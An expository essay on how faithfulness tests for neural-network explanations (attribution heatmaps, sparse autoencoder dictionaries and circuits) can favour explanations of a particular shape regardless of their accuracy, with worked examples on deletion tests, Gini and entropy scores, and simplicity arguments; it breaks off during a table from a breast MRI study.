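# How tests of interpretability favour explanations of a particular shape, whether or not they are true

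## Explanations of neural networks and the tests that score them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations controlled by millions or billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers, so nobody can find the reasons for an output by reading the program. Researchers instead build explanations that are smaller than the network and describe some of what it does, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a diagram of a few connected parts. Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, and researchers use numerical tests to choose between them.

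Many of the tests favour explanations of a particular shape, such as one compact region of a picture or a short list of parts, and can do so whether or not the explanation is right. How this happens depends on what the explanations consist of and what the test does to the network.

### A heatmap, a dictionary and a circuit

An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence, by how much it mattered to the model's output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the map for an input with K parts as a list of K numbers. Drawing these numbers over an image produces a heatmap. The simplest method uses the gradient. For an image $x$, a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the map records how fast that score changes when one pixel changes very slightly: $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial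 x$. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The map matches the animal only roughly, and much of it looks like speckle.

Other explanations describe the inside of the model. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the layers after it, and the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that rewrites these activations as a sum of a few directions, or fixed patterns across the whole list, from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, most of it zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each dictionary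 entry, called a latent, has a direction, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and an activation, which is its value in $z$ on the current input. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training pushes each latent to specialise on a single recurring pattern because only a few may be active at once.

The best-known latent comes from the dictionaries that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It activates when the model processes a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* reports that turning that latent up made the model's answers start to dwell on the bridge.

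A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one small enough to follow by eye, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It lets a model that writes Python code close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the string ends.

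### Remove or keep, then measure

Heatmaps and circuits were developed by separate research communities with separate vocabularies. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two rely on largely the same techniques, and that a common way of checking the results is also largely the same. Researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's performance falls. They can also do the reverse, keeping only what the explanation marks and measuring how much performance remains.

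| Explanation | Remove | Keep | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Blank out the highest-scoring pixels | Show only the highest-scoring pixels | Score of the predicted class |
| SAE dictionary | Set chosen latents to zero | Replace the activations with the SAE's version | Prediction error, or accuracy of a classifier that uses the latents |
| Circuit | Ablate the circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Performance on the task |

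Ablation means replacing a component's signal with zero, an average or its value from another input, to see what depends on it. The choice of replacement matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average signal as a kind of constant. So they replaced each signal with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name stands at this position but not which name. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead replaces every connection outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted input. Removing a pixel from an image also requires a replacement, such as black, grey, blur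 or noise, and Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, note that nobody has a theoretical justification for calling any of these truly uninformative.

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of input parts that the explanation selects. The removal test, called comprehensiveness, computes $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, the drop in score when $R is removed, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Its counterpart, called sufficiency, computes $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, the drop when only $R$ is left, and a small drop counts in the explanation's favour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight published scores in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original,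 what response from the model counts as favourable, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. A deletion curve, for instance, repeats the removal at many sizes of $R$ and averages the drops.

Dictionaries fit the pattern with some adjustment. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) substitutes the SAE's reconstruction for the real activations and measures the language model's prediction error, or loss, in three conditions:

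$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The result is 1 if the substitution does no harm and 0 if it is as bad as wiping out the activations. Other tests ablate individual latents. One test, covered in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trains small classifiers to recognise, for example, people's professions. It then zeroes the latents whose removal most damages the classifier for one profession, and compares that damage with the damage to the other classifiers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, reports several scores because raising any one of them can make a dictionary worse in other respects.

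Every test also has a grain, the size of the smallest unit it removes. For images that might be a pixel or a square patch, and for circuits an attention head or a single connection. *MechRL* (2026) calls the grain of a circuit a modelling choice. At the level of attention heads and the blocks between them, GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections, while Gao and colleagues divided their own models much more finely, down to single neurons and channels. The grain of the test may also differ from the grain of the explanation. When the test is coarser, its score applies to a coarser version of the explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole nodes, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes.

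### Faithfulness, shape and shape preference

All these tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

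Shanklin and colleagues point out that an explanation does not specify what it claims. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive and the explanation highlights the word "superb". This could mean that the rating depends on "superb", or that "superb" is enough to produce it. If the review also contains "wonderful", then "superb" may be enough for the positive rating but not necessary. The explanation would then score well on a test that keeps the word and badly on one that removes it, and both scores would be correct.

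An explanation's shape is the set of properties one can measure without consulting the model. These include how many bright pixels a heatmap has and whether they form one piece, how many edges a circuit has, how many dimensions a concept occupies, and how many latents are active on an average input (which SAE researchers call L0). Subhash and colleagues distinguish compactness from faithfulness in their survey, and *Extremal Contours* (2025), which presents a heatmap method, scores the complexity of its maps separately from their faithfulness.

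Circuit research separates size from faithfulness less clearly. Wang and colleagues treat minimality, meaning that a circuit contains no irrelevant parts, as a separate criterion from faithfulness and completeness. But *Have Faith in Faithfulness* says "circuit" generally means the *minimal* subgraph that behaves like the whole model, which makes smallness part of the definition. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges as their main measure of interpretability, though they concede that size is only a proxy for it. These uses of size are unobjectionable as long as size is reported separately, because a reader who dislikes the criterion can ignore that score. The problem arises when an explanation's shape affects its faithfulness score.

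A test has a shape preference if it scores two explanations differently because of their shape although they carry equal information about the model, or if the less informative one wins for the same reason. Write $T(E)$ for the test's score, with higher meaning better, and $I(E)$ for how much explanation $E$ tells us about the model. The preference shows itself in pairs where

$$I(E_1) \le I(E_2) \quad \text{but} \quad T(E_1) > T(E_2),$$

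provided that the advantage goes with the shape: it recurs across many such pairs, and it disappears when both explanations have the same shape.

$I$ is hard to determine, since the tests would be unnecessary if we could measure it directly. But it is known to be zero for heatmaps that a random generator draws without access to the model, because they carry no information about the model. A consistent gap in scores between random blobs and random speckle can therefore only come from their shape.

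Under this definition, a test also has no shape preference if it scores a true explanation higher because it is more informative. For example, the claim that ten components carry out a behaviour implies that the thousands of others are dispensable. This is a stronger claim than one that names a thousand components, so if it is true, the smaller circuit is more informative.

### Two neighbouring problems

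An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect to see, and faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates the two and illustrates the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who is given one alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) warns of the same risk in medical imaging, where a heatmap can overlap a tumour because of the structure of the image, without showing the evidence that the model used.

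Some tests measure plausibility directly, for example by checking whether the brightest pixel of the heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Wang and Wang construct a counterexample using a linear classifier of handwritten digits, where each pixel's exact contribution is known. They change the classifier's weights so that the top left corner adds the same large amount to the score of every class. This doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but a correct heatmap now peaks in the corner, outside the box, and so fails the test.

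Shape preference is harder to spot because it can occur in tests that involve no human judgement. The shape a test prefers also need not be the most plausible one. For example, a compact blob over an empty patch of sky is an implausible explanation, while scattered dots are plausible if the photograph shows a flock of starlings.

The other neighbouring problem is search bias, a method's own tendency to produce explanations of a certain kind. Smilkov and colleagues proposed a remedy for speckled heatmaps that makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps:

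$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, which makes the result look smoother. It conjectures that the average is also closer to how the network classifies, since gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, but the smoothing would favour coherent maps even if the conjecture were wrong. *Extremal Contours* goes further and designs its method to return compact outlines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained under a sparsity constraint, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) explains, and the pruning procedure of Gao and colleagues minimises task error and circuit size together. Explanation methods can also have biases unrelated to shape. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines how text attribution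 methods favour particular words and positions.

Search bias affects which explanations are available to compare, while scoring bias, which includes shape preference, affects which of them scores highest. Scoring bias can be studied with explanations from any source, including ones drawn by hand. In practice the two biases reinforce each other. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) identifies 26 methods that work by removing features and recording the effect, which is also how the tests work. *MechRL* trains its circuit-finding program with a faithfulness score as the reward. If such a score favours a particular shape, the search will learn to produce that shape, and a good score afterwards will be partly a result of that training.

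### What a fair ranking would require

Suppose two heatmaps of the gazelle photograph, which is 224 by 224 pixels, each select 5,000 of its roughly 50,000 pixels. One selects isolated pixels all over the picture, and the other selects a single disc, about 80 pixels across, on the animal's head. The network may depend on scattered pixels, even though most people would trust the disc. Smilkov and colleagues say that one cannot tell in advance whether such speckle is a faithful description or an artefact. A fair test must give the higher score to whichever heatmap shows the pixels the network relies on.

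That would require removal to take away the information in the selected pixels and do nothing else. Isolated pixels resemble their neighbours, so a network may recover much of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed. But thousands of black dots also make a picture unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Cutting out the disc removes a whole region but leaves a hole with a sharp round edge. These side effects are of different kinds, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

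The size of the regions the test removes also has to suit both maps. If the test removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph contains 196 of them. The disc touches about thirty patches and the rest score zero, so the order of removal is clear. An even scatter puts about 25 selected pixels into every patch, so all the patches score nearly the same and the order is close to arbitrary. The test would then penalise the scattered map because patches of that size are too coarse to represent it. The test also has to measure the same property for both maps, either whether the prediction depends on the selected pixels or whether those pixels are enough to produce it.

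Researchers can check one requirement of a fair test without knowing what the network really does. For each of many images, they can make one map of 5,000 pixels scattered at random and another of a randomly placed disc with the same area. Both maps are meaningless, so a test that is fair to both shapes should give the two sets the same average score. If the averages differ, the raw scores of the two gazelle maps are not comparable.

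## Three reasons to prefer a simple explanation

Suppose random discs outscore random speckle on some test. A researcher might still defend the test by arguing that compact or sparse explanations deserve the advantage. The reason could be that people find simple explanations easier to use, or that networks compute with few parts at a time, which would make a sparse explanation more likely to be true. Or the advantage may have no justification, because it comes only from the way the test turns an explanation into a number.

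These claims are easy to confuse. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned traffic-sign classifiers, deleting the parts that contribute least, and studied heatmaps of the smaller networks. They write that pruning makes the maps more comprehensible, "which improves their faithfulness". But a map can become easier to read without becoming more accurate. Only the claim about how networks compute would make a sparse explanation more likely to be true, and whether it holds depends on the network.

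### Easier to use

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort a person needs to understand it. They cite experiments in which this effort strongly affected how useful explanations were. For example, when the explanation was a set of rules, people found it harder to verify the model's output if the rules were more complex. Even an accurate diagram of GPT-2 small would be little easier to follow than the model itself if it kept most of the roughly 32,000 connections.

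How much simplicity people need depends on what they are doing. Someone refused a bank loan wants a short list of things to change. Subhash and colleagues contrast this with a scientist studying a model that predicts protein interactions, who may prefer a long explanation with some false leads to a short one that omits a discovery. So a usability score has to be designed for a particular user, and a formula that scores every heatmap the same way doesn't account for who is using it.

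An explanation can also be easy to use without being accurate. Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, two variants of the gradient method, discard negative signals as they pass back through the network and produce unusually clean maps. According to studies reviewed by Subhash and colleagues, these maps are among the simplest but are unfaithful and hardly depend on the labels used in training. Errors in these maps are more dangerous because readers find the maps easy to act on.

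### More likely to be true

Philosophers of science have long treated simplicity as a mark of truth, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this idea to explanations of neural network internals. They start from a case in which two research groups explained how the same model carries out an algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They rank simplicity among the three most important, alongside success on new data and being hard to adjust after the fact.

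One argument for simplicity comes from statistics. A complicated hypothesis has more freedom to fit chance patterns in the data, so it tends to predict new data worse. This is a good reason to distrust a large circuit found by a search that used a hundred sentences. But the researcher can check for this problem directly by testing the circuit on sentences that weren't used in the search. If the circuit passes, this argument gives little reason to prefer a simpler one.

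The other argument is that simple explanations are more probable before anyone looks at the data. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, show what this requires with an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Alternatively, worn gears would make the clock run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip. Suppose that each of the three faults is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and always produces its effects. The simple explanation says that the first fault is present and the other two are absent, while the complex one says the opposite. The odds in favour of the simple explanation are

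$$\frac{p(1-p)^2}{p^2(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Simplicity is evidence of truth only when causes are rare. If each fault is present in 20% of clocks, the simple explanation is four times as likely as the complex one. If each is present in 80% of clocks, the simple explanation is only a quarter as likely as the complex one, because it requires two faults to be absent when each is usually present.

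The same calculation applies to circuits. If two circuits account for a behaviour equally well, and one has ten components and the other twelve, the odds in favour of the smaller circuit are $((1-p)/p)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that any given component takes part. With $p$ at 1% the odds are 9,801 to 1, and with $p$ at 60% they are 4 to 9, so the larger circuit is more likely. These numbers are only illustrative, because training adjusts all the components together and they are unlikely to be independent. But they show that the argument for the smaller circuit depends on how many components usually take part, which has to be found out separately because it can't be inferred from the simplicity of an explanation.

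The pruning experiments of Suwal and colleagues offer some support for sparse explanations. Heatmaps of the pruned classifiers were sparser than those of the unpruned ones, and they did better on a test that removes pixels and fills each gap with an estimate from neighbouring pixels, as one would expect if a network with fewer working parts has a simpler true explanation. But pruning changes the network as well as the map, so the result doesn't show that the sparser of two maps of the same network is more faithful. The diffuse maps of the unpruned classifiers may have accurately described more diffuse computations.

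Whether a network computes sparsely also depends on what one counts. If a classifier recognised forest with a single internal feature that responds to tree texture anywhere in the picture, its computation would be sparse in features but spread over nearly all the pixels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently. A checkerboard heatmap on a 224 by 224 image marks 25,088 pixels, but a line or two of code can draw it. Fifty pixels chosen at random are far fewer entities, yet specifying them takes several hundred bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question.

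Even if we know that a network computes sparsely, we cannot tell from sparsity alone which explanation is correct. If its output depends on exactly one of four pixels, the four maps that each mark a single pixel are equally sparse, but three of them are wrong.

### Simplicity as a cue to probability

People nevertheless tend to treat simple explanations as probable ones. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both, or two other diseases had caused one each. The students did not know how common the diseases were, and 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. When Lombrozo asked them to justify this choice, 39% said it was more probable.

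They would be right if all the diseases were equally rare, so Lombrozo's later experiments gave participants the frequency of each disease. Participants still needed disproportionate evidence to accept the two-disease explanation. Choosing the simple explanation when it was unlikely could also lead them to overestimate how common its disease was. They stopped preferring the simple explanation once the frequencies unambiguously favoured two diseases. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* similarly reports little or no effect of simplicity, probably because participants could see the joint probabilities.

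Vrantsidis and Lombrozo traced part of the error to people overlooking absent causes. In three studies, they told 982 participants which causes each explanation ruled out, but people tended to ignore that information and so could favour the simple explanation even when the complex one was more probable. They made this mistake less often when the scenario described each absence as a cause with its own effects. People may make the same mistake with a small circuit, which includes ten components and implicitly rules out thousands.

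These participants were judging clocks and aliens, and specialists may do better with networks. But a researcher comparing two heatmaps is usually in the position of Lombrozo's first group, with no figures for how often a pixel or a component matters. Without such figures, the researcher has the least evidence to counter a preference for simplicity.

People also have no single preference for simplicity that a score could copy. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) found that people count the unexplained causes in an explanation, not all of its causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that their preference for simpler explanations was strong, modest or reversed depending on how the causes and effects were connected.

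### Scores computed from the map alone

In the case of some published scores for attribution maps, nobody needs an experiment to find out whether they reward a shape, because they openly measure sparsity. The two most common are the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, and entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. Take a map with $N$ non-negative values and sort them from smallest to largest, so that $v_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $v_{(N)}$ the largest. The Gini index is

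$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, v_{(i)}}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}}.$$

For entropy, first divide each value by the total to get its share $p_i$, and then compute

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. A high Gini index or a low entropy means that a few pixels hold most of the total.

Suppose an image has four pixels, A to D, and a network's output depends only on A. A map that puts everything on A has the sorted values 0, 0, 0 and 1, so $G = (2 \times 4 - 4 - 1)/4 = 0.75$, the highest value possible with four pixels. An even map has $G = 0$, because the weights in the formula, −3, −1, 1 and 3, cancel out. A map that puts everything on D, which the network ignores, has the same sorted values as the first map, so it also scores 0.75.

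| Map | A | B | C | D | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the pixel that matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Concentrated on an irrelevant pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The even map is uninformative, but it gives A some credit. The map concentrated on D is wrong, yet both scores rank it as highly as the correct one. Anyone who used these scores to measure faithfulness would be judging the maps only by their shape.

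Sorting discards the position of every value, so the Gini index also doesn't depend on whether the bright pixels touch. The two gazelle maps described earlier both score about 0.90 because each has only 5,000 equally bright pixels, even though these are scattered in one map and gathered into a disc in the other.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that scrambling the pixels of a heatmap leaves its Gini index and entropy unchanged. They grant that concentration can be a useful sign of low noise, because noise in the gradients tends to spread small values over the whole picture. But a map can also be concentrated because a few noisy pixels have enormous values. They believe this happens with IDGI, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and weights each pixel by its squared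 gradient.

Myana and colleagues compared six methods, and IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks they tested. On one of these networks, ViT-Base, IDGI scored 0.93 and SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.65. Yet SmoothGrad's maps overlapped the outlines of the objects about sixteen times as much. Overlap measures plausibility, so this doesn't prove that IDGI's maps are unfaithful. IDGI did far better than SmoothGrad when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Evidently we can infer little about which pixels a map highlights from how concentrated it is, and we need some other test to decide whether they are the right ones.

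The premise that few pixels matter is especially doubtful for aerial and satellite images. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) argue that it comes from ordinary photographs, in which a few distinctive features identify an object, whereas land cover repeats over large areas. In their example, an image that is almost entirely forest, the Occlusion method, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output, highlighted the forest evenly and received a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, highlighted a small area and received 0.47. Klotz and colleagues call the LRP map compact but misleading. They note that the Occlusion map is easy to read although most of its pixels are bright, so the index also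 fails here as a measure of readability.

Their verdict on faithfulness is less certain, because the reference map shows where the forest is and a classifier might rely on only part of it. Occlusion also has faults. Klotz and colleagues found that covering part of a field with a black patch raised a network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. But the Gini index would rank the LRP map first whichever of the two maps was faithful. The index also tends to favour explanations of classes that occupy a small part of the image, so a method's average score may depend on which classes are in the dataset.

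### When a separate score stops being harmless

Defenders of sparsity scores can reasonably reply that a simplicity score misleads nobody if researchers report it separately. Suwal and colleagues justify sparsity as an aid to comprehension, measure it with the Gini index, and use another test for faithfulness. Myana and colleagues recommend treating concentration as a secondary, descriptive statistic.

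That protection disappears when someone combines the two numbers. LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the network's behaviour nearby, minimises the sum of the linear model's error and a complexity penalty. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ for each feature used. One explanation has an error of 0.10 with three features, and another has an error of 0.06 with eight. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the totals are 0.13 and 0.14, so LIME selects the shorter explanation. At $\lambda = 0.005$ they are 0.115 and 0.10, so it selects the more accurate one. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ changes the result even though the network stays the same.

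Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar difference, $\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The weighting of accuracy against complexity is better justified here, because if $k(E)$ is the negative logarithm of the explanation's prior probability, the formula ranks explanations by how probable they are given the data. But this again assumes that simple explanations are more probable for the network in question.

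A safer practice is to show the whole trade-off, with the most faithful explanation available at each level of complexity. Subhash and colleagues discuss this approach, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who single out a method called compact proofs as promising. Compact proofs make the approach rigorous by turning an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value, and recording that value and how much computation the proof needs. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A correct account of the mechanism permits shortcuts that keep the guarantee high, so a short explanation has no advantage unless it still supports a good guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

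Simplicity can also enter a test that has another name. One of the ten scores that Klotz and colleagues examine replaces a network's weights with random ones, draws the heatmap again and measures how much more complex it has become:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}$$

The test is meant to check that a map depends on what the network has learned. But $\xi$ is an entropy, and dividing by it rewards methods whose original maps were simple. If randomising the weights raises the entropy from 2 to 5, the score is 1.5, but the same increase from 4 to 7 scores only 0.75. This version of entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, so it treats a perfectly even map as the simplest possible, whereas the entropy in the table above treats it as the most complex. A reader who sees only a "randomisation" score would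 not know that it favours simple maps, or which kind of simplicity it favours.

The same problem can undermine the trade-off curve. If the faithfulness test already scores compact maps higher, a researcher who also rewards compactness separately counts it twice.

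## Deleting pixels or patches from the input

The most popular tests of a heatmap's faithfulness are deletion and insertion. The deletion test ranks the pixels of an image from the highest score to the lowest. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with something meant to be uninformative, such as black, and records how much probability the unchanged network still gives to its original answer. Then it replaces the next batch, and so on until the whole image has gone. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the score as

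$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ top-ranked pixels, and $f_t$ is the probability of class $t$. This is the area under the curve of probability against pixels removed. A low score is good, because it means that the probability collapsed early.

The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high area under the curve is good. Restoring the top $k$ pixels leaves the same picture as deleting all the others, so insertion is deletion that begins with the least important pixels, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling every value in a heatmap doesn't change the result.

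The formula leaves several choices open. Deleting the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network, so most researchers delete many at once. Some delete the next few hundred pixels in the ranking, wherever they lie. Others delete whole regions, which makes the test spatially coarser and requires a rule for turning pixel scores into region scores. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which studies images of rock samples, makes typical choices. It divides each image into superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar neighbouring pixels, and ranks them by their average score. It then deletes them in 20 groups and fills the gaps with the image's average colour.

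### Differences smaller than a patch

A small example shows how the size of the deleted region affects the test. An image has eight pixels, all with the value 1, divided into two patches of four. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In patch A, one pixel has a weight of 3 and the rest have 0. In patch B, all four pixels have a weight of 1. The model's output is 7.

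The exact heatmap gives every pixel its true weight. A blurred heatmap gives every pixel the average of its patch, which is 0.75 in A and 1 in B. Suppose a deletion test replaces whole patches with zeros in order of their average score, highest first. Both maps rank B first, so for both the output falls from 7 to 3 and then to 0. The blurred map wrongly gives the four pixels in A equal weight, but the test cannot detect this error.

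| Unit removed | Exact map | Blurred map |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 3, 0 |
| Pixel | 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0 |

At pixel level the exact map wins, because it removes the pixel with a weight of 3 first. Its deletion score is 1.25, against 2.81 for the blurred map. (The fractions in the table are averages, since the blurred map doesn't say which pixel of A to remove first.)

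A test therefore can't detect differences between explanations at a finer scale than the regions it deletes. When those regions are patches, a method that finds the exact pixel has no advantage over one that can only draw coarse maps.

The rule for pooling pixel scores can distort the result more than this. If the test ranked patches by their highest pixel, the exact map would put A first and the output would go 7, 4, 0, so it would score worse than its own blurred version. Averaging causes a similar problem when segments differ in size. Suppose the important pixel in A were a segment by itself. Its average would be 3 and the average of B would be 1, so the test would remove the single pixel first, although removing B lowers the output more. In a linear model, ranking segments by the sum of their scores would give the right order.

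The shape of the region matters too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, notes that a narrow river branch gets a different relevance when a large square covers it than when a segment follows its banks.

Testing a heatmap one pixel at a time would work for a linear model, because the effect of removing a pixel doesn't depend on which others have been removed. In a deep network it does, and testing single pixels also has another problem.

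### When random speckle wins

In 2022, Wang and Wang ran a deletion test with single pixels on the ImageNet validation photographs, a standard collection for image classifiers. They compared six explanation methods with a random ranking of the pixels. The random ranking should have come last, but early in the test it lowered the network's score faster than several of the methods did. This advantage faded as more pixels were deleted.

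Grad-CAM was one of the methods that did poorly. It takes the coarse grid of features in a late layer of the network, weights each feature by its gradient, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, so its maps are smooth blobs. The three methods that did best (the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet) all mark isolated pixels. Studies reviewed by Subhash and colleagues had found the last two unfaithful.

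Wang and Wang then mixed the two kinds of map. They took Grad-CAM's top $N$ pixels, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000, and deleted them in random order. This hybrid beat both random deletion and Grad-CAM. Its lead over Grad-CAM was largest when about half of these pixels had been deleted. At that point, on average, only half of the deleted pixels were ones Grad-CAM would have deleted by then.

The hybrid is Grad-CAM with the order inside the region scrambled. Scrambling cannot add information about the network, so the less informative explanation did better because of its shape, meaning how its pixels were arranged. Wang and Wang caution that the area covered, the isolation of the pixels and their number cannot be varied one at a time. For example, scattered deletion touches the whole object early on, whereas deletion in Grad-CAM's order starts at a single spot, though this is also a difference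 in arrangement.

Isolated holes disrupt an image classifier so much because its early layers consist of small filters that respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which in a photograph are usually alike. For the two gazelle maps, which each select 5,000 pixels, blackening the scattered pixels creates about 18,000 places where a black pixel borders an intact one, while blackening the disc creates about 320. A 3 by 3 filter covers at least one black pixel in about 61% of its positions when the scattered pixels are blackened, and in about 11% when the disc is. The later layers were not trained on the resulting signals, so the output can fall even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. Retraining the network on altered images removes this problem, but tests that do this tend to favour the opposite shape.

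In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show photographs in which random deletion changes the prediction even though most of the content is still clearly visible. In some other examples, the network labels the altered photograph "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain". SmoothGrad came first on all three convolutional networks they tested, whether the test deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with an average colour. They suspect that it won because its maps scatter their pixels across the image.

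A gentler replacement doesn't necessarily prevent this. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes an experiment that used a simple inpainting algorithm to fill each gap from its surroundings and avoid visible artefacts. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, still produced by far the steepest initial fall, and then its curve levelled off. The review attributes this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that happen to fool a network.

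### What fills the hole

A breast MRI study published by Poolpol and colleagues in September 2026 shows how much the results of a deletion test depend on what replaces the deleted patches. They tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer, a network that cuts each image slice into patches and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. In this kind of network, a test can remove a patch without replacing it by blocking attention to it. They compared this attention masking with three ways of painting over the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and for Grad-CAM, where lower is better.

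| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

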